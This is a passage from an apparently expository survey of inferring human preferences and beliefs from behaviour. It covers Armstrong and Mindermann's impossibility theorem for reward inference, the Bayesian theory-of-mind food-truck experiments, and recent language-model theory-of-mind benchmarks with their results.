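The proof starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between its best total, M, and its worst total, m, and pairs it with its negative. A plan that earns G under the original earns −G under the negative, where the best possible total is −m. The plan's regret is therefore M − G under the original and G − m under the negative. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Both reward functions are compatible with what the person does, so watching the person cannot rule out the one with the larger regret.

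*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar theorem and a very small example. In the example, the true reward might favour either of two states, and no strategy does better than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

These are worst-case results, and an observer who starts with sensible odds on different rewards might do much better. But to update those odds on the smoker's behaviour, the observer also needs to know how likely each planner is, and cannot learn that from behaviour.

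NIPS 2018 accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and published the referees' reports on the submitted draft. One referee thought the regret theorem added little to the 2017 result and advised giving more weight to the argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Results of this kind usually disappear once we prefer simple explanations (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

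Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is N bits long. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy π. Another turns π into the indifferent planner and adds a reward of zero. The program for this degenerate pair is therefore at most N + c bits, where c is the length of the added instructions. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, because "give 1 to whatever π does" and "take the action with the highest reward" are also short instructions. All three pairs therefore have programs close to the minimum length, however complicated the person is.

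A similar argument covers any sensible pair of a planner p and a reward R. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. A smoker who wants to quit but pursues that goal imperfectly behaves the same as one who wants to keep smoking but acts against that goal, with the same lapses. The descriptions of the two pairs differ in length by only a few instructions.

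These proofs depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions above never add more than c bits, and they prove their results for languages where c is small. Most ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a simple loop. But what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question, and this definition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

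The size of c also matters because, as the referee who questioned the regret theorem noted, the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c. The standard way to turn simplicity into a prior also halves the probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all and the degenerate ones were 20 bits longer, the observer would favour the sensible pair by about a million to one. The degenerate pairs must therefore be shorter than the sensible one to defeat Occam's razor, and Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove that they are.

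Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. A measure that counts running time would not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. It might penalise the greedy pair, whose planner has to work out the whole policy again for each action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this pair can be nearly as fast if its planner is allowed to read the reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still treat the smoker as indifferent at work and greedy at home.

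### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum length (Conjecture 9). They argue for this informally, since a precise definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

Their main argument is that a reasonable pair must contain details that the degenerate pairs leave out. In one well-known experiment, asking people to think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. A reasonable pair would have to describe how strongly anchoring affects the person in every situation, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair, for example, needs no such detail because in it the person never makes a mistake.

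They also argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. When researchers argued with people about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, some changed their minds. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore means adding information about whoever is judging. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and have not found one.

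The argument's weak point is that something complicated can still be the simplest explanation available. A human policy is itself enormously complicated. If people's brains really contain something like goals and a flawed process for pursuing them, describing those parts might be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then need slightly longer programs, because they would have to build the policy from the same parts. A long history of failure doesn't settle the question either, because people took a very long time to find the laws of physics.

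Simplicity might help if some short rule derives the person's mistakes from their policy, because a reasonable pair then need not be much longer than the policy. Without such a rule, a reasonable pair has to be longer because it must also contain the list of mistakes. A physicist can test a proposed law against new events, but all compatible pairs make the same predictions about the smoker. Even if Conjecture 9 is false, the pair (−p, −R) still fits the policy. A prior might favour the sensible pair over it by only the length of two minus signs, which is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants to quit.

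Some readers thought this was ordinary philosophical scepticism, like the worry that a demon is deceiving us about the world. In *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong replied that such worries usually do not matter in practice. But mistakes about what people want do matter to anyone building a machine to act on those wants, and favouring simpler explanations does not correct them.

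### Looking inside the planner

The theorems assume that the observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the process that produces the policy could contain more evidence, and illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house and calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently.

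Alice might call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or she might call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and thinks from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's thinking as a program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half. This would tell us which goal she has only if we knew which parts of the program stood for the cards and which for Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

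Even understanding a program fully may not be enough to identify its preferences. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a 2017 blog post that preceded the paper, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. The machine might want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It might have wanted to press the second all along, in which case the switch lets it do so. Or the switch might change what it enjoys. Armstrong gives the machine's entire algorithm, but all three readings remain possible.

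### Assumptions that people already share

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts never establish what ought to be. They call the shared assumptions *normative assumptions*, because these concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption.

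Asking the smoker does not remove the need for assumptions, because a complete policy already covers everything the person would say as well as everything they would do. A smoker who says "I wish I could quit" may be sincere or may be saying what they think the listener wants to hear, and some compatible pair fits each possibility. To choose between them, most of us rely on the good assumption that people are usually sincere about such things.

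It is not clear how many of these an observer needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario that requires only a few. People would label some clear examples of biases such as anchoring, and a learning system would work out the rest. But if human judgements about mistakes vary as much as the argument for Conjecture 9 suggests, a few labels may not be enough.

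The observer can also consider only a restricted set of planners. Assuming softmax choice, for example, rules out the anti-greedy planner. Developers of language models commonly make this assumption when they train a model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to explain why developers cannot simply learn how the judges choose and what they value at the same time.

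A more realistic assumption about how people choose may not be enough to identify their reward. Psychologists often find that people do not discount future rewards at the constant rate γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy for it. An assumption can also be too narrow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for modelling people's errors assumed a fixed policy, which excludes anyone who is still learning.

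### Values that support each other

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's values are more predictable than researchers usually assume, because many of them serve other values. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she values being vaccinated, and she values that because she does not want flu. An observer who knows one of these values can infer the other. Most of us are confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, though we have never seen how they behave around scorpions.

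In his proposal, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. If she has no feelings about vaccination itself, being vaccinated is worth

0.1 × (−10) − 0.3 × (−10) = 2

This structure is evidence against the greedy explanation, that Miriam simply enjoys the injection. Enjoying the injection would give us no reason to expect her to wash her hands during a flu outbreak.

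But the structure does not rule out reversing the sign of every value. Miriam would then want flu, being vaccinated would be worth −2, and the formula would still hold. We reject that explanation because we assume that she is trying to get what she wants, which is an assumption about her planner. De Font-Reaulx makes this assumption explicitly. In his paper, he aims to predict values that people have never had a chance to show, rather than to refute Armstrong and Mindermann. He also leaves open whether a machine should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless.

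### Why more data does not solve it

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2015) described the difficulty before Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorems. In his "easy" version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress on this version.

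Christiano writes that a model of mistakes "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair" when a machine is meant to do better than an expert rather than copy one. Such a machine has to distinguish the parts of the expert's behaviour it should keep from those it should drop, and a model of the expert's mistakes lets it do so.

Even perfect predictions would not show which cigarettes were mistakes, so the usual way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, is not enough. Christiano also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He thinks cognitive science might eventually find an answer but will more likely show that the question was badly defined.

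He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When someone drives from one place to another, they behave fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He does not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a computer could learn the planner instead of having researchers specify it. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but random error cannot explain why students so often finish late rather than early.

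Because of the theorem, they had to make assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that evidence from one task helps with the next. This still allows for someone who pursues the opposite of their goals in every task, so they separately tried adding the assumption that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks and the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

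In both cases the planner was a neural network with a structure suited to step-by-step planning. When the rewards were known, they trained the network to turn 7,000 rewards into the matching behaviour. They then kept the network fixed and, for 1,000 new tasks, adjusted the reward until the network reproduced what the person did. When the rewards were unknown, they first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

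The "people" were programs moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly and another looked only a few steps ahead. A third overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and a fourth underestimated it. The remaining two were time-inconsistent, and only one of them took future temptation into account when planning. Each program also had a version that made random errors. To score each method, the researchers gave a perfect planner the reward the method had inferred and measured what share of the maximum reward the planner would collect. Each of the table's first two columns gives averages over six programs.

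| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume softmax choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
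| Exact planning calculation in place of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either of the standard models. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because approximating a planner with a network greatly reduced performance. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners about 87 per cent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. This holds for the programs without random errors. With random errors, the exact calculation did badly, scoring only 9 per cent in two of the six cases, so a learned planner was much safer.

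The results without the near-optimal start illustrate the theorem. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the programs' moves after the walls of the grid had changed. For the perfect planner, the version that recovered almost none of the reward made the best predictions, with 72 per cent correct. The exact calculation recovered the most reward but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves. Exact prediction is difficult because grids often have several equally good moves, but selecting the method with the best predictions would still have meant selecting the one that learned least about the goal.

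These results all come from simulations, and Shah and colleagues regard their assumption that biases are shared across tasks as strong. People may well have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who plans meals carefully may be bad at meeting deadlines.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and leave out the planner. They collect examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it, and train a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum score for every kind of program. It also worked for simulated robot arms that reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be worked out from the wrong one. For example, a network trained on many arms that reach for the point opposite their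 goal can learn to infer the goal from that point.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given. But the proof assumes that people behave the same way during training and afterwards. The rewards in their experiments came from a simulator, which stores the goal of every task. For a real smoker, someone would first have to decide which cigarettes were mistakes, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from such estimated rewards as an open problem.

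## Inferring what someone believes and wants at the same time

In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to explain what people do by what they think and want. *Bayesian theory of mind* models this ability as a form of inverse planning. It assumes that people plan well given their beliefs, and treats both their beliefs and their wants as unknown.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) illustrates the approach with a student looking for lunch. The campus has three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student likes Mexican food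 best and expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although that truck never appears.

### From steps to mental states

The calculation starts by listing what the student might want and believe. In the 2011 version, each truck has one of seven values between −20 and 100, which allows 343 sets of desires. An initial belief assigns probabilities to the far spot holding the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The observer's prior gives roughly equal weight to every combination of desires and initial belief.

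For each combination, the model follows the student's walk step by step and calculates which parts of the campus the student can see from each position. It allows a small chance, 0.1 in the version that fitted best, that the student overlooks something in plain view. The model then updates the student's belief by Bayes' rule. Before the corner, the student sees nothing that indicates which truck is in the far spot. At the corner, the student can see the Lebanese truck there, and the belief that the Mexican truck is in that spot drops sharply.

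The model also has to predict what a student with these desires and this belief would do next. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and eating at a truck earns that truck's value and ends the walk. Finding the best plan means solving a POMDP, because the student has to weigh the penalty for looking round the corner against the chance of finding something better there. The student then chooses an action by the softmax rule.

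For one glance and one action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the whole inference as a single product. With O for what the student sees, it is

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, D the student's desires, B₀ and B₁ the beliefs before and after the glance, and A the action. From right to left, the terms are the prior, sight, the belief update and planning. A longer walk adds more terms of the same kind. To infer the desires alone, the observer sums over the beliefs, as with the drinks machine.

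### What the detour reveals

A simplified campus shows why the detour is informative. Suppose the Korean truck is two steps from the office, the corner is four steps further on, and the far spot is two steps beyond the corner. Going straight to the Korean truck takes 2 steps. Looking round the corner and eating at the far truck takes 8, while looking and coming back to the Korean truck takes 10.

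Suppose the student would eat at the far spot only if the Mexican truck were there, and thinks this has probability p. Looking is worthwhile if

p × (U(Mexican) − U(Korean) + 2) > 8

A student who looks must therefore prefer Mexican food to Korean by more than 6, however confident they are, and think there is a reasonable chance the Mexican truck is there. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck might like Korean food best, or love Mexican food but doubt that the Mexican truck is there.

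We can turn this into probabilities with a few more assumptions. The student's favourite truck is worth 30, the next 20 and the last 10, but the observer does not know how the student ranks them. The student expects one of the three possibilities for the far spot with probability 0.8 and gives the other two 0.1 each. The six possible rankings and three possible beliefs make 18 combinations, which the observer considers equally likely. The softmax parameter is 0.5.

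Someone who likes Mexican best and Lebanese least, and expects the Mexican truck, looks round the corner with probability 0.69. After seeing the Lebanese truck, they turn back with probability 0.98, so the likelihood of the whole walk is 0.68. For someone who likes Korean best, that likelihood is about 0.02. Combining all 18 gives the following probabilities.

| | Before the walk | Goes straight to Korean | Reaches the corner | Sees Lebanese, turns back |
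|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican best | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Likes Korean best | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Likes Lebanese best | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Expected Mexican | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Expected Lebanese | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Expected nothing | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The observer learns little about the student's beliefs from the direct walk. The detour shows that the student wanted and expected something other than Korean food, and turning back shows that that food was not Lebanese. An observer who assumed that the student knew about the Lebanese truck all along would have to treat the detour as a random error, and would put the probability that the student likes Korean best at 0.62 and Mexican best at only 0.34.

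For the two neighbours with umbrellas, a change in probabilities could offset a change in utilities and leave every choice the same, and something similar seems possible here. A mild fan of Mexican food, who values it at 14 more than Korean and thinks the truck has a 0.5 probability of being there, is exactly indifferent about looking. So is a devoted fan who values it at 38 more but puts the probability at 0.2.

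A different layout separates the two fans. If the corner is three steps past the Korean truck and the far spot is six steps past the corner, looking is worthwhile when p × (U(Mexican) − U(Korean) − 3) > 6. The left side is 5.5 for the mild fan, who goes straight to the Korean truck, and 7 for the devoted fan, who looks. The umbrella swap would have to rescale everything in the state where the Mexican truck is present, including the effort of walking. This is impossible in the model, where a step is assumed to take the same effort whichever truck is there. Walking therefore provides a fixed unit for measuring desires, but only by assumption, much like the bets whose payouts have the same value in every state.

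### Comparing the model with people

To test the model, the 2011 team showed short animations of such walks to 17 people from MIT's participant pool, and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The animations differed in the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and whether a truck occupied the far spot. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed about the far spot before setting off.

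Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's predictions in 54 animations that ended with the student eating. They left out animations that stopped at the corner, which had confused many participants. The 2017 paper analysed 73 animations, including incomplete walks. It appears to use the same ratings, so the similar results are probably not independent. Both papers describe the same number of men and women, the same exclusion and the same 78 original animations. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human rating, where 1 would be a perfect match.

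| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student's belief never changes | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When the model could not attribute false beliefs to people, its predictions about desires got worse, as well as its predictions about beliefs. We should expect this if people infer beliefs and desires together. An observer who cannot explain a detour by a mistaken expectation has to explain it by an odd preference or by chance.

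The model in the last row predicts ratings from how far the student moved towards each truck, without representing the student's mind. The researchers fitted its ten weights to the ratings. It did as well as the full model on beliefs, which weakens the case that people's belief ratings in this experiment required inverse planning. But its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within each, and it did worst of the models on desires.

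Participants' judgments in another experiment in the 2017 paper were harder to predict from movement cues. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online and excluded 24 because of server errors. Participants knew that the student liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. They could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the student's path. The Afghani and Burmese carts could also be closed. In one path, the student looks into the north hall, walks to where the west hall is visible, and returns to eat in the north. Most participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart, presumably closed, was in the west.

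In this task, the observer uses someone's behaviour to learn about the world, which works only if that person has seen something the observer has not. Over 19 paths, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for a version in which the student knows everything, 0.61 for a model based on movement cues, and 0.46 for a version in which walking takes no effort.

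### Why beliefs are harder to infer than desires

The full model matched people's ratings of beliefs less closely than their ratings of desires. The 2011 paper suggests that actions often show what a person wants. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it. Infants infer goals from actions well before they can reason reliably about false beliefs.

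The 2017 analysis gives a more specific reason. People's desire ratings depended mainly on the type of walk, such as going to look and then turning back, and hardly at all on the exact layout of the campus, while their belief ratings depended on both. The model showed the same pattern. Among walks of the same type, its belief ratings had three times as much variance as its desire ratings.

The simplified campus shows why. With the original distances, someone who values Mexican food at 14 more than Korean will look around the corner if they think the probability that the truck is there is above 0.5. If the corner were two steps further away, the probability would have to be above 0.67. The detour makes the order of their preferences equally clear in both cases, but how strongly they must have believed the truck was there depends on the distance. Even when the distance is known, the detour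 gives only a lower bound on that probability.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The student was a triangle on a screen, so it had no real beliefs to check the inferences against. In later work, researchers set the goals and beliefs of simulated people, so they could check whether the inferences were correct.

### Using language models as planners

In a kitchen with dozens of objects, solving a POMDP for every possible goal and belief takes too long. Newer systems use a language model to estimate how likely each action would be if the person had a given goal and belief. The rest of the method stays the same. To compare two explanations, the system multiplies the likelihoods of the actions under each one by the probability that the person's beliefs would have changed as that explanation assumes.

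*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests such systems on 134 simulated videos of people looking for things at home, with an average of 36 actions per video. In one case, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, opens and closes a cabinet, and moves on. A cupcake is in the microwave, which she has not yet opened. Suppose a language model gives her next step a probability of 0.6 if she wants the cupcake and 0.1 if she wants the glass. That step multiplies the odds that she wants the cupcake rather than the glass by six.

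The test has 600 two-option questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. The belief questions state the person's goal. For example, if Jennifer wants a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet that contains none, the right answer is that she thinks there is a cupcake inside. Some goal questions similarly state the person's belief. This makes the task easier than the food-truck problem, where the observer knows neither the belief nor the goal.

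Jin and colleagues' system, BIP-ALM, turns the video and accompanying text into a list of objects, positions and actions. It then estimates the likelihoods with a small language model trained on simulated household activity. They compared it with general-purpose models that answered the questions directly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images and text at the time, was right 94 per cent of the time when the person's belief was true and 13 per cent when it was false. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so GPT-4V was systematically treating the real contents of the cabinet as what the person believed.

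It did even worse, at 4 per cent, when someone opened a container, looked inside and closed it again without taking anything. The person must want something that was not there. Most onlookers easily make the same inference when someone opens a door and turns around.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, wanted to use much larger language models without having to retrain them. They trained a small model on household behaviour and measured how this changed the probability it gave each action. They then applied the same change to the large model:

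π(a) ∝ π_large(a) × π_trained(a) / π_untrained(a)

If training raises the small model's probability for an action from 0.1 to 0.3, the method triples the large model's probability for that action, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. On the questions about closing a container, this adjustment raised a 405-billion-parameter model's score from 21 to about 76 per cent. Its overall score was 81.3 per cent, compared with 76.7 for the best earlier method and 93.0 for people. It still scored about 80 per cent when the researchers moved the stories to settings such as ancient Egypt and outer space.

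Interactions between people add more unknowns. *MuMA-ToM*, a test by Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), has 900 questions about 225 simulated interactions. In one example, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She may have been mistaken while trying to help, or she may have known it wasn't there and misled him. Several combinations of belief and intention can fit the same events equally well, so when Shi and colleagues ask about one unknown, they specify what to assume about the others. Their system, LIMP, describes events in ordinary language, so it can use an existing language model without further training.

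Relationships add more unknowns. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) models some of what two people do as joint actions, and infers whether they have a social connection and how much one values the other's welfare.

In most of these systems, researchers decide in advance which mental states to consider. *AutoToM* (2025) automates that choice. It starts from the latest moment in a story, has a language model propose possible beliefs or goals, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate an answer. It adds another kind of mental state if this makes its model of the person more useful for the question, then adds earlier moments until the result is good enough.

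### Scores, and what the systems confuse

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, compared several of these methods with their own, PIP-ToM. PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each person in a story has seen, heard and done, and uses only suitable evidence from that record to adjust each explanation's score. The table combines their figures with Zhang and colleagues' figures for the trained version of BIP-ALM and the 405-billion-parameter planner. Scores are percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give about 50 in the first two columns and 33 in the last.

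| Method | Language model | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| BIP-ALM | Llama 2 (7B), trained | 80.3 | 73.3 | – |
| BIP-ALM | GPT-4o | 64.3 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| LIMP | GPT-4o | 60.0 | 50.7 | 76.6 |
| Scaled Bayesian planner | Llama 3.1 (405B), guided | 87.1 | 76.9 | – |
| *AutoToM* | GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| No inverse planning | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.4 |
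| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |

The best system now does slightly better than people on both tests. GPT-5.4, a newer language model, answered the belief questions almost perfectly without any inverse planning, but did no better than chance on the goal questions. Beliefs seem easier to infer than goals here, the reverse of the food-truck result, probably because the belief questions give away the goal.

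A system can score highly on these tests and still confuse what is true with what a person knows. Liao and colleagues wrote 50 short scenarios in which someone sees an object in one place before it moves to one of two others. Each scenario has four versions, covering both destinations and whether or not the person sees the move. *AutoToM* identified the person's belief correctly in all four versions of only 18 per cent of the scenarios, although it nearly always identified the object's real location. PIP-ToM got the belief right in all four versions of 96 per cent.

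When the researchers removed PIP-ToM's separate records, its accuracy on unseen moves fell from 99 to 22 per cent. In all 78 errors, it gave the object's real location as the person's belief. An assistant with this fault would infer that someone searching an empty drawer knew it was empty and had some other reason to search it.

These scores also do not measure whether PIP-ToM's probabilities are well calibrated. They may not be, because PIP-ToM raises or lowers the score for each explanation by factors that its designers describe as heuristic. Picking the best of three answers does not require calibration, but a helper deciding whether to act on a guess would need to know how likely the guess is to be wrong.

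### Learning beliefs and desires from paths

Another approach is to train a neural network to recognise beliefs and desires directly from where people go. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated pedestrians who walk to 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed tastes and may wrongly believe that some places are closed, when all of them are open.

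The network receives a pedestrian's past walks, some recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place and whether they think it is open, then uses these estimates and the current path to predict the destination. During training, the simulator supplies the correct beliefs and desires. If a pedestrian stops going to a favourite café, the network can learn to infer that they think it has closed. A real person might equally have grown tired of the coffee. The simulation rules this out by keeping tastes fixed, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would distinguish the two explanations.

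Halfway through a walk, the network identified the right destination 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for Bayesian inverse planning with a good model of how the pedestrians move. At the end of the walk, when the path makes the destination nearly obvious, the network was right 56 per cent of the time and inverse planning 93 per cent.

The network was much worse at recognising false beliefs. It judged correctly whether the pedestrian thought a place was open 76 per cent of the time. Answering "open" every time would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time, because no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed. On a fairer measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of real false beliefs that the network found with the share of its reported false beliefs that were real, it scored 33 per cent. Removing the belief estimates changed the accuracy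 of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

This design lets researchers edit an estimated belief or desire and see how the prediction changes. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with those typical of another category, such as food, raised the predicted probability of going to a place in that category by 0.14 to 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 0.02. When Doering and colleagues gave the simulated pedestrians the edited beliefs or desires and let them choose again, the network's top prediction matched the new choice in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the edit and the setting.

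Part of the difficulty is that false beliefs were rare in the simulation, and performance improved when they were more common. Another part is that a belief affects behaviour only when it concerns something the person wants. Someone who never eats Lebanese food will take the same route whether or not they think the Lebanese truck has come.

### Where the approach breaks

All these methods choose only among the explanations they are given. In the food-truck model, the far spot can hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, and the student cares only about lunch and walking. If the student went round the corner to meet a friend, the observer would still divide all the probability among the listed explanations, and would probably conclude that the student had a false belief about the Mexican truck. The pedestrian network has the same limitation because its 24 places are built in.

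Language models can propose explanations that no researcher thought of, but the tests so far barely measure how well they do this. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that BIP-ALM and LIMP have been tested only on multiple-choice questions. The right explanation is always among the options, so the models don't have to generate it, which is the hardest part of the problem in ordinary life.

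The food-truck model also does not explain where the student's initial belief came from. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue that an observer needs to know what a person has heard, from whom, in what order and how much the person trusts each source. In their example, Sam sees a bag labelled "chocolate" after a trusted friend has told her it contains popcorn. Bayesian theory of mind usually deals only with what a person can see. It could represent Sam's belief about the popcorn, but would have to treat it as a guess in the prior rather than infer it from the conversation. Gurney and Marsella offer a formal framework for such histories but have not yet tested it on people.

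A more basic assumption is that people plan well. In five of the 78 food-truck animations, the student took a long route around the building when a shorter one was available. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model made the detour sensible. These cases produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 results, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

Baker and colleagues think people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, a task humans and other animals have faced throughout their evolution. They accept that observers might also assume efficient planning in areas where people plan badly. The model would then correctly describe how we judge each other, but those judgements would be wrong, and an assistant that copied them would make the same mistakes.

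The amount of calculation also grows quickly. The experiment with three hidden carts had 24 possible worlds. Ten objects in eight cupboards can be arranged in more than a billion ways, and a full belief assigns a probability to each arrangement. Exact planning is impractical for most POMDPs of this size, though approximate methods can handle some with millions of states. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate belief about each object, which needs only 80 probabilities here. But separate beliefs cannot represent someone who thinks two glasses are in the same cupboard without knowing which one.

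Language models replace some of this calculation, but running them also takes computation. On a set of stories about what people think other people think, *AutoToM* used 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) per question with GPT-4o, and 225,000 with a much smaller, less accurate model. People may use a method that needs less computation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer could start with a rough guess about the student's beliefs, infer the desires from the path, and then use those desires to revise the guess, without considering every combination at once.

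Finally, these models allow the student to be wrong about where the trucks are, but not about what a step will do. Someone who walks into a dead end because they think it is a shortcut has a different kind of false belief, and the food-truck model would have to explain the wrong turn by what they hoped to find there.

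## Mistaken beliefs about what one's actions will do

The student looking for lunch knows how walking works and is mistaken only about what is round the corner. Other people see the whole situation but misjudge what their actions will do. In a landing game, a pilot who can see the craft, the ground and the landing site may still crash because they underestimate gravity.

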